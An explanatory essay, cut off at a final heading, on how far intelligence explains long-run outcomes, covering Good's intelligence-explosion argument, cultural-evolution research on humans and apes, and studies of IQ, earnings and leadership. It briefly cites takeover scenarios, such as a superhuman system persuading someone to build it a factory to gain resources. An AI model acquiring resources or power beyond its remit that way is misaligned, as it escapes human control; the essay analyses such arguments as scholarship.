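# How Much Intelligence Shapes Long-Run Outcomes, and What AI Capability Trends Can Tell Us

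## What is being claimed about intelligence and about trends?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, but people with firm views tend to reason in one of two ways. Some argue that humans came to dominate other species because they were more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans will remake the world again. Others use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements, such as AI test scores or computer chip speeds, and extending it until it reaches a level they care about.

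Neither the argument from trends nor the argument from intelligence is new. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) identifies the American historian Henry Adams as an early extrapolator. In 1904 he generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought, and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The classic statement of the argument from intelligence is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Writers often make both arguments without separating them, so it is hard to tell which one supports the conclusion.

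### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher sceptical of sudden leaps in AI, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". The narrow one is cognitive ability, which is what a single mind can do by thinking, such as reasoning, learning and remembering. IQ tests try to measure this. The broad one is goal-achieving ability, which is the capacity to reach a wide range of goals by any means, including tools, money, allies and authority. People generally agree that cognitive ability contributes to goal-achieving ability, but they disagree about how much. Sending a spacecraft to the moon, for example, takes factories and fuel as well as a good deal of thinking, so a genius without those resources could not do it.

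Some definitions fall between the two. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (quoted in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a note on an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton). His definition mentions goals but counts only the thinking used to achieve them, so it leaves open how much of that ability depends on other things.

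The claim that the more intelligent party wins can mean two things. If "intelligent" means good at achieving goals, the claim is true by definition, because the ability to achieve goals is more or less the ability to win. No defeat could count against it, since the loser would turn out to have been less intelligent. If "intelligent" refers to cognitive ability, the claim is about the world and could be false. An argument can go wrong by using both senses: AI systems will out-reason people, the more intelligent party wins, therefore AI systems will win. The first premise is about cognitive ability, but the second is only safe if it is about goal-achieving ability. Connecting them requires knowing how much more of an outcome a given increase in cognitive ability yields with other inputs held fixed. This quantity, called the returns to intelligence, can't be derived from a definition.

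Some people who expect intelligence to win avoid this mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, has favoured scenarios in which a system starts with almost no resources and uses its intelligence to get them, for instance by persuading someone to build a miniature factory from existing technology. He is claiming that enough cognitive ability would let a system acquire whatever else it needs to achieve its goals, which may be wrong but isn't a tautology.

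A related complaint is that the word "intelligence" can sound like an explanation without helping anyone predict anything. Yudkowsky himself made this complaint about "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), arguing that people who call something "an emergent phenomenon" feel that they have explained it, though they expect nothing that they did not expect before. XiXiDu, a user of the forum LessWrong, then rewrote the essay as *The Futility of Intelligence*, which tests the word by deleting it from the sentence "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" or replacing it with "magic". The word adds nothing if the sentence conveys as much after the change.

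A reader replied under the post that "intelligent" is no worse an explanation than "fast". The reader argued that saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or a lazy opponent, just as saying General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out luck and larger numbers. Another reader answered that a general who wins four evenly matched battles may credit his genius, but one in sixteen equally skilled generals would have the same record by chance. The two cases seem to differ because anyone can time the cheetah before the race, while people mostly infer the general's intelligence from his victories, and then it cannot explain them. Explaining a success by intelligence requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on that success.

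### Good's argument, step by step

Good was a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. His argument runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
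5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave this condition out, but Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term "singularity" for such an explosion, kept it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

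The first three steps are close to pure logic. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity. The fourth step needs a substantive assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers, who has given the most careful account of this step, shows in *The Singularity* (2010) that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain is about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Whether machines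 designing machines produces an explosion or a modest improvement therefore depends on how large each generation's gain is relative to the last, and Good did not have that number.

The thesis could fail if returns diminish, if there is a ceiling on how intelligent any system can be, or if greater intelligence doesn't make a system better at design. Chalmers adds a technical worry that percentage differences in intelligence only make sense on a particular scale. For any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. A defender has to choose a scale that matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

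The argument continues in discussions of recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. AI companies now talk about this process, and researchers have begun to model and measure it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) starts from Good and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He doubts that design is a single skill. Machines improve quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, especially code, but a computer can't check the choice of a research question or the decision to abandon a failed approach in the same way. If he is right, a system could become far better at much of the work of AI design and still depend on people for the rest.

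### One bottleneck or many

Good's fourth step also assumes that a shortage of clever design is what holds machines back. Economists would call clever design a bottleneck here, meaning an input whose scarcity limits the result however abundant the other inputs become. Vinding builds two deliberately crude models around this point, at opposite ends of a spectrum.

In his first model, human cognitive ability is by far the main driver of technological and economic progress and the main bottleneck to it, while tools matter much less. If so, once machines surpass people at a sufficient set of cognitive tasks, the machines' own abilities become the bottleneck. The machines keep improving those abilities, and the world economy might double in months or weeks.

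On the second model, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many. People are one node in a network that also contains mines, power stations, scientific instruments and chip factories, and the tools of each period largely determine which tools can come next. In a sense, technology has been improving itself for centuries, though slowly and across the whole network. Machines overtake people gradually, over decades or longer, and growth roughly follows its existing trend because manufacturing and energy still limit how fast it can go.

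Vinding loosely assigns people to the models. Those near the first are Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the rationality teacher Anna Salamon. Those near the second include the technologist Ramez Naam, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler fit neither. Both doubt that a single self-improving system will far outpace everything else, and expect progress to spread across an economy full of AI systems, which sounds like the second model. Yet both think it quite likely that growth will become explosively fast, as the first model predicts. These views are consistent, because machines that can build factories and dig mines as well as think may relieve many bottlenecks at once.

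Vinding prefers the second model, partly on historical grounds. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, and those of some earlier groups may have been 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average, yet technology has advanced enormously. This is good evidence that progress can come from something other than better brains, but weaker evidence about what better brains would do, because nobody had them during that period. A defender of the first model can also point out that the human population grew greatly, so the total amount of thinking increased even if its quality did not.

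Vinding's other main argument is that computers have been vastly superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet no explosion followed, and world growth rates have drifted down since the 1960s. He takes seriously the reply that arithmetic was the wrong skill and that planning or programming might be the right one, but he doubts it because making better hardware depends heavily on the hardware one already has. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he imagines a million times as many agents working on software and expects hardware production and energy to become the limits soon afterwards. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can, a restatement Hanson could accept while answering yes.

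### Four claims that come apart

Good did not stop at the explosion. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his forecast that someone would "more probable than not" build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". The forecast contains a date and an outcome, and neither follows from the five steps. Most arguments about transformative AI since then have likewise combined several claims:

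1. Intelligence explains past outcomes, such as the human dominance of other species.
2. More intelligence would keep paying beyond the human range.
3. AI capability will reach a given level by a given date.
4. That level of capability will produce a given outcome, such as much faster economic growth or the loss of human control.

Measured trends bear on the claim about dates. A curve through past test scores can suggest when AI systems will reach a certain score, so long as the curve keeps its shape, but it doesn't show how much reaching that score would matter. It is easy to slip from one question to the other, as Adams did when he measured coal and drew a conclusion about thought. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently made a claim about dates. According to Salvaggio, Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months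 away, and that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Even if both predictions are right, they don't establish who would hold power in 2030. Patel discusses intelligence and power in a separate essay.

Arguments about intelligence bear mostly on the other claims, such as the extrapolation from the past to machines beyond the human range. In the exchange under XiXiDu's post, the reader who had defended the word "intelligent" observed that a dog would make a terrible general and a chimpanzee a slightly less terrible one, and that reading Clausewitz to the dog would not help. He expected the pattern to continue above the human level. His opponent could question that extrapolation without disputing the point about animals. He objected that the evidence linking IQ to success in life comes mostly from the middle of the range, where there are enough people to study.

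The step from capability to outcome receives the least scrutiny. Fisher and Severini point out that public debate routinely asks whether human-level AI would transform society for better or worse without first asking whether it would transform society at all. They think disagreement over that first question depends more on how people interpret the history of technology than on technical knowledge. Chalmers raises a similar problem when he distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, from the capacities people care about, such as the capacity to do science, take over the world or be happy. An explosion in the self-amplifying capacity would increase the others only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and the correlation may be much stronger for science than for happiness.

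These claims are not fully separate. If AI speeds up AI research, Good's argument gives a reason to expect capabilities to grow faster, so it also bears on dates. Trends in economic growth are also some evidence about outcomes. Still, the claims are separate enough that reasonable people can accept some and reject others. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level of it. He disputes only that the growth of their intelligence would then accelerate for long enough to make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide to dates because he saw software as the larger obstacle, but he still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

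Yudkowsky is perhaps the clearest case of someone who gave up a forecast based on trends but kept his view of what superhuman intelligence would do. In a 1996 essay, he predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating trends in computer hardware. As Chalmers notes, the essay is now labeled "obsolete", and Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither the date nor the reasoning from hardware. The failed prediction is evidence against that way of forecasting, but it has little bearing on what superhuman intelligence could accomplish.

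## Did intelligence make humans the dominant species?

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about six million years ago. Their brains have the same general plan, although the human brain is roughly three times larger. The difference in their control over the world is far greater than that. Humans could clear the chimpanzees' remaining forests, while chimpanzees have no comparable power over humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares people after the arrival of superhuman machines to gorillas today, whose fate depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

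The argument from dominance is that a modest gain in intelligence brought our species an enormous gain in power, so a further gain in machines could do the same for them. "Modest" and "enormous" are imprecise here, because nobody has a scale for comparing a threefold difference in brain size with a difference in control of the planet. A bigger problem is the assumption that human power comes from the cognitive ability of individuals. Many anthropologists credit cumulative culture instead, which is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what any one person could invent. On this view, a lone human without that inheritance would be no great threat to chimpanzees. Katja Grace has also used this view to argue against the case for AI catastrophe.

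### Toddlers and apes

One way to separate the two explanations is to test humans before they have absorbed much culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who can talk but are years away from reading or school. Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a trick from a demonstration.

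If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should have been ahead mainly on the social ones. The average shares of correct responses were as follows:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
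| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Grasping what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. In their view, children become skilled at learning from others early, and they use this skill to learn most of what adults can do and apes can't.

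The tie on physical tasks is less informative than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times the children's age, and the children still had much of their development ahead of them. A believer in general intelligence could argue that the human advantage appears later. It is also unclear how well the tests detect differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either these animals are about as clever as chimpanzees, or the tests miss differences that matter and might also have missed one between chimpanzees and children.

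The social gap is more robust, but about half of it comes from the learning-by-watching task, which gave each participant only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Still, it is the task closest to what cumulative culture requires, and the difference was very large, with children scoring 86 per cent and chimpanzees 10. The children also did better on physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, for example from a noise. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to what people ordinarily call intelligence.

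### Tasmania

If human power comes from learning from others, people with the same brains should do better when they have more people to learn from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thought he had found a natural experiment in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) reports that the Europeans who arrived ten millennia later found people with about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any society known at the time. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of those tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets.

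Some of the difference seems to reflect loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago they left one for every fifteen, and then bone tools disappeared altogether. Fish bones vanish from the record at about the same time, and Tasmanians reacted with disgust when Europeans offered them fish. Henrich concedes that the early fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians never fished. He thinks this would be just as puzzling, because other people on cold coasts did fish.

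He answers the suggestion that Tasmanians simply didn't need better tools in their climate by comparing them with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego. These groups lived ten degrees further south and ate much the same things, yet they had bows, barbed harpoons, fishing nets and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials to make. There were also at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

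To explain how isolation could cause a loss of skill, Henrich built a mathematical model. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Let α be the typical shortfall, β the spread of results around it, and N the number of people learning from one another. The average skill then changes in each generation by

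Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term lowers skill because copying is imperfect, and the second raises it because the best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), and declines if N is smaller.

This threshold is about 1,670 learners for a difficult skill, where the shortfall is eight times the spread, but only 83 for an easier one, where it is five times the spread. Henrich puts the Tasmanian population at about 4,000, which leaves roughly 800 learners for a given craft after he excludes children, the elderly and the sex that didn't practise it. With 800 learners, the population would gradually lose the difficult skill but keep improving the easier one. This fits his reading of the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while bone tools disappeared.

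### The case against the Tasmanian story

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists reject nearly all of this. They first object to the assumption that people copy the most skilled person available. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, or only copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. People who lose some skill can also practise more, trade, or accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler tool.

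Their archaeological objection is more damaging. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water.

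Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied within months in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They point out that the 2004 paper had already considered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The model fails to apply only if a society never copies success, and they cite evidence that foragers learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. Henrich's side seems to me to win this part of the dispute. However, they leave their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and say that little depends on a single example.

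The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two supported a link between population size and complex tools. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself reported such a link. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions that population size may predict tools better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

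Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies should have counted the people who share information, because a small band that trades widely may belong to a very large pool of learners. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure contact between groups independently, a defender of the theory can explain away any small group with good tools by supposing that it had many contacts.

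### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In the best-known one, published in 2013, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew his own version on a computer, which scored it. After each of 15 rounds, he saw his teammates' designs and scores. Most students' first designs were worse than the video's example, but by the end, those in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten it. These two group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of a larger group may level off quickly. Henrich, who wasn't involved, concluded that "it's better to be social than smart".

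Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded instead that the larger groups had done worse.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes a study by the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which newcomers learned difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, from either one person or five. Those who learned from five did markedly better over successive generations. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper planes flew further over the generations only when each person had a single predecessor to copy. People with two or four predecessors had better planes to copy but did not improve on them, perhaps because they had too much to keep in mind.

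The kind of task may explain the difference. A person can improve a paper plane alone by throwing it and refolding it, but a complex knot is hard to work out without help. In Henrich's model, too, group size matters most for skills that are hard to discover alone. But the groups in these experiments were all far smaller than the populations in dispute, so the experiments are much better evidence about whether group size can affect skills than about whether it did in those populations.

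### Cognitive niche or collective brain

The argument over group size rests on an older one about where human inventions come from. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations, but people can reason about cause and effect and devise a trap or a poison within a lifetime, so their prey has no time to adapt. In Pinker's account, language and cooperation are important because they let people share what they have worked out, but the inventions themselves come from reasoning.

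*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) emphasises culturally learned knowledge over individual intelligence. One example is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers gathered nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate, but didn't prepare it as the locals did, and they starved while eating it. They were presumably as intelligent as the locals, but they lacked a procedure that nobody could easily have worked out in time. *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends the idea to invention in general. It treats a society as a kind of brain, in which new ideas come from luck, small improvements and combining existing ideas. The rate of new ideas depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they vary.

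The stories about explorers show that reasoning can fail to replace inherited knowledge in an emergency, but not how much reasoning went into producing that knowledge. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) came closer to testing this by having both people and computer programs build virtual artefacts. Human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, which supports Pinker. Groups also produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, which supports Henrich. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. These findings suggest that reasoning and learning from others multiply each other's effects, so it may not make sense to ask which one made humans dominant.

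### What the timing shows

Vinding observes that human brains have not grown in 20,000 years, while technology has changed beyond recognition. This might seem to settle the question in favour of culture, because brains that stayed the same size can't explain why technology changed. The comparison of Tasmania with Australia follows the same reasoning, but between places instead of over time.

But brain size is a rough measure of what a mind can do. The children in the ape study were no better than chimpanzees at judging quantities, which Herrmann and colleagues take as a sign that human mathematics starts at an ape's level and depends on later teaching. An adult who has learned written numbers can do things that someone with an equally large brain could not have done 20,000 years ago. So culture has probably increased cognitive ability since then.

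Population growth doesn't neatly replace brain growth as an explanation either. Adam Powell and colleagues argued in 2009 that denser populations caused complex tools and art to spread in the late Stone Age. Vaesen and colleagues reply that, according to newer genetic estimates, the population was shrinking in Africa and at a historic low in Europe when this change reached each continent.

The most important limit on the timing argument is that something constant can still be a precondition. Oxygen doesn't explain why a house burned down on a particular day, but the house couldn't have burned without it. Chimpanzees have had just as long as humans to build up a culture since the two lines split. Some groups of apes pass on habits, but they have accumulated nothing comparable to human culture. Something in individual human minds must account for that difference, and cumulative culture may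 require a threshold level of intelligence, or of some part of it.

Henrich's formula makes this reply more precise. He assumes that cognitive ability is the same across our species, which is sensible when comparing Tasmanians with Australians. But α and β both depend partly on the learner's mind, and the threshold population grows exponentially with α/β. Lowering that ratio from eight to seven cuts the threshold from about 1,670 learners to about 620. A species that copies as poorly as chimpanzees did in the tests might need an impossibly large population to improve any difficult skill. Henrich's model therefore implies that a modest difference in how well individuals learn could separate a species with cumulative culture from one without it.

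On this view, intelligence still played a large role in the human past, but the human case is weaker evidence about machines. If the great jump in human power came from crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, we can infer little from it about what more intelligence brings to creatures already past that threshold. For machines to make a similar jump, they would need to gain something comparable to culture itself, or extra intelligence past the threshold would have to bring high returns for other reasons.

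### Whether AI inherits the limit

If the cultural account is even partly right, the comparison with apes exaggerates what a single clever machine could do. Chimpanzees lost out to large human populations with weapons, farms and knowledge built up over generations, not to one bright human. A machine cleverer than any person but cut off from human knowledge would be in roughly the position of Burke and Wills, and it would face billions of people who had the knowledge it lacked.

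Actual AI systems are not cut off in this way, because developers train language models on more than a thousand times as much human writing as any person could read. The models therefore start with much of the knowledge that people took millennia to collect. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that such a system can rely on a store of knowledge "immensely greater than that of any human individual". But the written record leaves things out. A description of the 14 steps for making an arrow may omit how the wood should feel, and small errors in that craft ruin the result.

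Heylighen doesn't expect this knowledge to make language models seek power. He argues that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, whereas the models get their goals from users' requests. If he is right, the analogy with human dominance fails because the models lack that drive, however capable they become. His argument is less reassuring when a user asks a system to compete.

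Copying is the other way AI differs from a human apprentice. A master craftsman passes on an imperfect version of a skill over many years, while a developer can duplicate a trained model exactly in minutes. In Henrich's terms, α falls to zero, and no skill need be lost because too few learners remain. But exact copying also reduces β to zero, so the formula gives no improvement for any value of N. A million identical copies that make the same mistakes aren't a million independent minds, although they can still divide up a job, and chance or different instructions will make them behave somewhat differently. A developer would have to make the copies differ in useful ways, and be able to tell which had done best, to get from them what Muthukrishna and Henrich think societies get from their members.

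## Do smarter people and smarter nations fare better?

Humans and chimpanzees differ in both cognitive ability and culture, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. People who grow up in the same country share much of their culture but differ in cognitive ability. Psychologists can test them when they are young and see how their lives turn out. This comes closer to measuring the returns to intelligence than any comparison with apes, although people who score well also tend to differ in other ways, such as health and upbringing.

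Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 when test scores don't help predict an outcome and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

### Job performance

For decades, work psychologists regarded cognitive ability as the best single predictor of job performance. The standard estimate of the correlation was 0.51, which researchers reached by adjusting the raw average of 0.28 upwards to correct for two problems. The first is that supervisors' ratings measure performance imprecisely, which hides part of the true relationship. The second, called range restriction, is that employers rate only the people they have hired. If a firm turns away low scorers, its employees have fairly similar scores, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants.

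*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction. They had estimated its size from firms that used the test to choose whom to hire, then applied the estimate to studies of existing employees, most of whom were hired without it. The revised correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.31. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that the best predictor may be structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions.

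Critics reply that leaving range restriction uncorrected makes the estimate too low, and that the revision doesn't account for how complex each job is. Cognitive ability probably matters more in complex jobs, so a single average can understate its importance in those jobs and overstate it in simpler ones. The true average may well be above 0.31, but 0.51 is now hard to defend.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

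Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, higher than about 98 per cent of people. Suppose that ability and some outcome, such as career success, both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. This person's expected outcome is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 73 per cent of people.

Outcomes for people with this score vary around that expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954. The top 1 per cent of outcomes begins 2.326 standard deviations above the population mean, which is (2.326 − 0.6) / 0.954 = 1.81 of these smaller standard deviations above the expected value. Someone with this score has about a 3.5 per cent chance of reaching it.

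Someone of average ability has a 0.7 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, and someone with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to do so. Still, more than 96 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 don't reach the top 1 per cent, and about a quarter do worse than average. Even with the older correlation of 0.51, their chance of reaching it would be only about 6 per cent.

### Are the highest earners the cleverest?

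A correlation measured across a whole population may not hold near the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

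Luck could produce this pattern. In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu simulated people of varying skill who attempt something many times, with each success making the next more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that very skilled people succeed most of the time anyway, so a lucky start adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and those who get lucky early can build equally extreme records. These lucky people outnumber the very skilled at the top, even though skill improves everyone's chances.

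However, the plateau doesn't seem to exist in neighbouring Finland or Norway. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts, including 336,000 men with complete earnings records from age 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Above that, the Finnish curve kept rising and got steeper. Among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, 29 per cent had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, who studied over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found no plateau in either. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners.

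Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possible cause is that his figures include income from running a business, while the Swedish ones cover only wages. The Swedish top 1 per cent also contains only about 590 men. Two larger datasets show no plateau, so the Swedish plateau is probably peculiar to Sweden or to the Swedish data.

The returns to intelligence depend on how much clever people earn, and the plateau, even if it is real, only describes how clever high earners are. In Finland, average earnings rise with test scores at every level, and fastest near the top. Finnish men in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability were far more likely than other men to have wages in the country's top 1 per cent, but their wages were that high in only 11 per cent of the years between ages 35 and 45.

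### Can a person be too clever?

Among 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies, those with higher cognitive ability in youth did better on most measures of education, work, health and social life. Where ability made a difference, the relationship was usually close to a straight line, and nearly all the departures from it were too small to matter in practice. This gives little support to the belief that extra ability stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 26 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome.

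Studies of ordinary populations contain few people with extremely high ability. The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to find such people. His team gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test, which separated children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age. Even within the top 1 per cent, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents. Of 320 participants who had scored at a level reached by about one child in 10,000, 44 per cent had a doctorate by age 38. They had volunteered for a talent search, so they may also have had unusually ambitious families.

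The Finnish conscripts show a similar pattern without that problem. According to figures Terviö cites, about 7 per cent of those with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. Invention and research depend heavily on thinking, so it makes sense that ability predicts them better than it predicts most of the outcomes in the American and British studies.

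None of this shows exactly how cognitive ability leads to success. *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course* (Hauser, 2010) concludes that ability affects economic success almost entirely through education. Clever people may learn more at school and do better work as a result. But they may also get degrees that employers demand whether or not the job needs them. In that case, some of the apparent return to intelligence comes from beating others to a limited number of good jobs, and making everyone cleverer would not create more of those jobs.

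### Chief executives and politicians

If cognitive ability were the main reason people became leaders, leaders would be among the smartest people in their country. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer tested this in *Are CEOs born leaders?* using military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. They also had each man's height and a psychologist's rating of his noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

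The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on cognitive ability and 92 per cent on noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability. An extra centimetre of height raised the predicted chance of becoming a chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

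More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. Many of these men had chosen other careers, but among them, lower-level managers outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the traits.

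Swedish politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population on the cognitive test and members of parliament about 0.84. Candidates who lost local elections scored lower than those who won, and the winners scored lower than mayors. Family background explains only part of the gap, since the difference in scores between elected politicians and their own siblings was still 70 per cent as large as that between politicians and the population. But doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all outscored mayors.

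These results are close to what a correlation of 0.3 between cognitive ability and income would predict, so they aren't good evidence that ability stops mattering at the top. The median large-company chief executive earns more than 99.9 per cent of the population, which puts him 3.09 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. His expected cognitive ability is then 0.3 × 3.09 = 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 82 per cent of people. The real figure is 83 per cent. The match is partly luck, because chief executives aren't a random sample of people with high incomes. Still, it shows that leaders can be clever but rarely brilliant even if more ability always helps. So many other things affect who gets to the top that those who get there are unlikely to be extreme in any one of them.

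### Does a nation's average matter more than a person's score?

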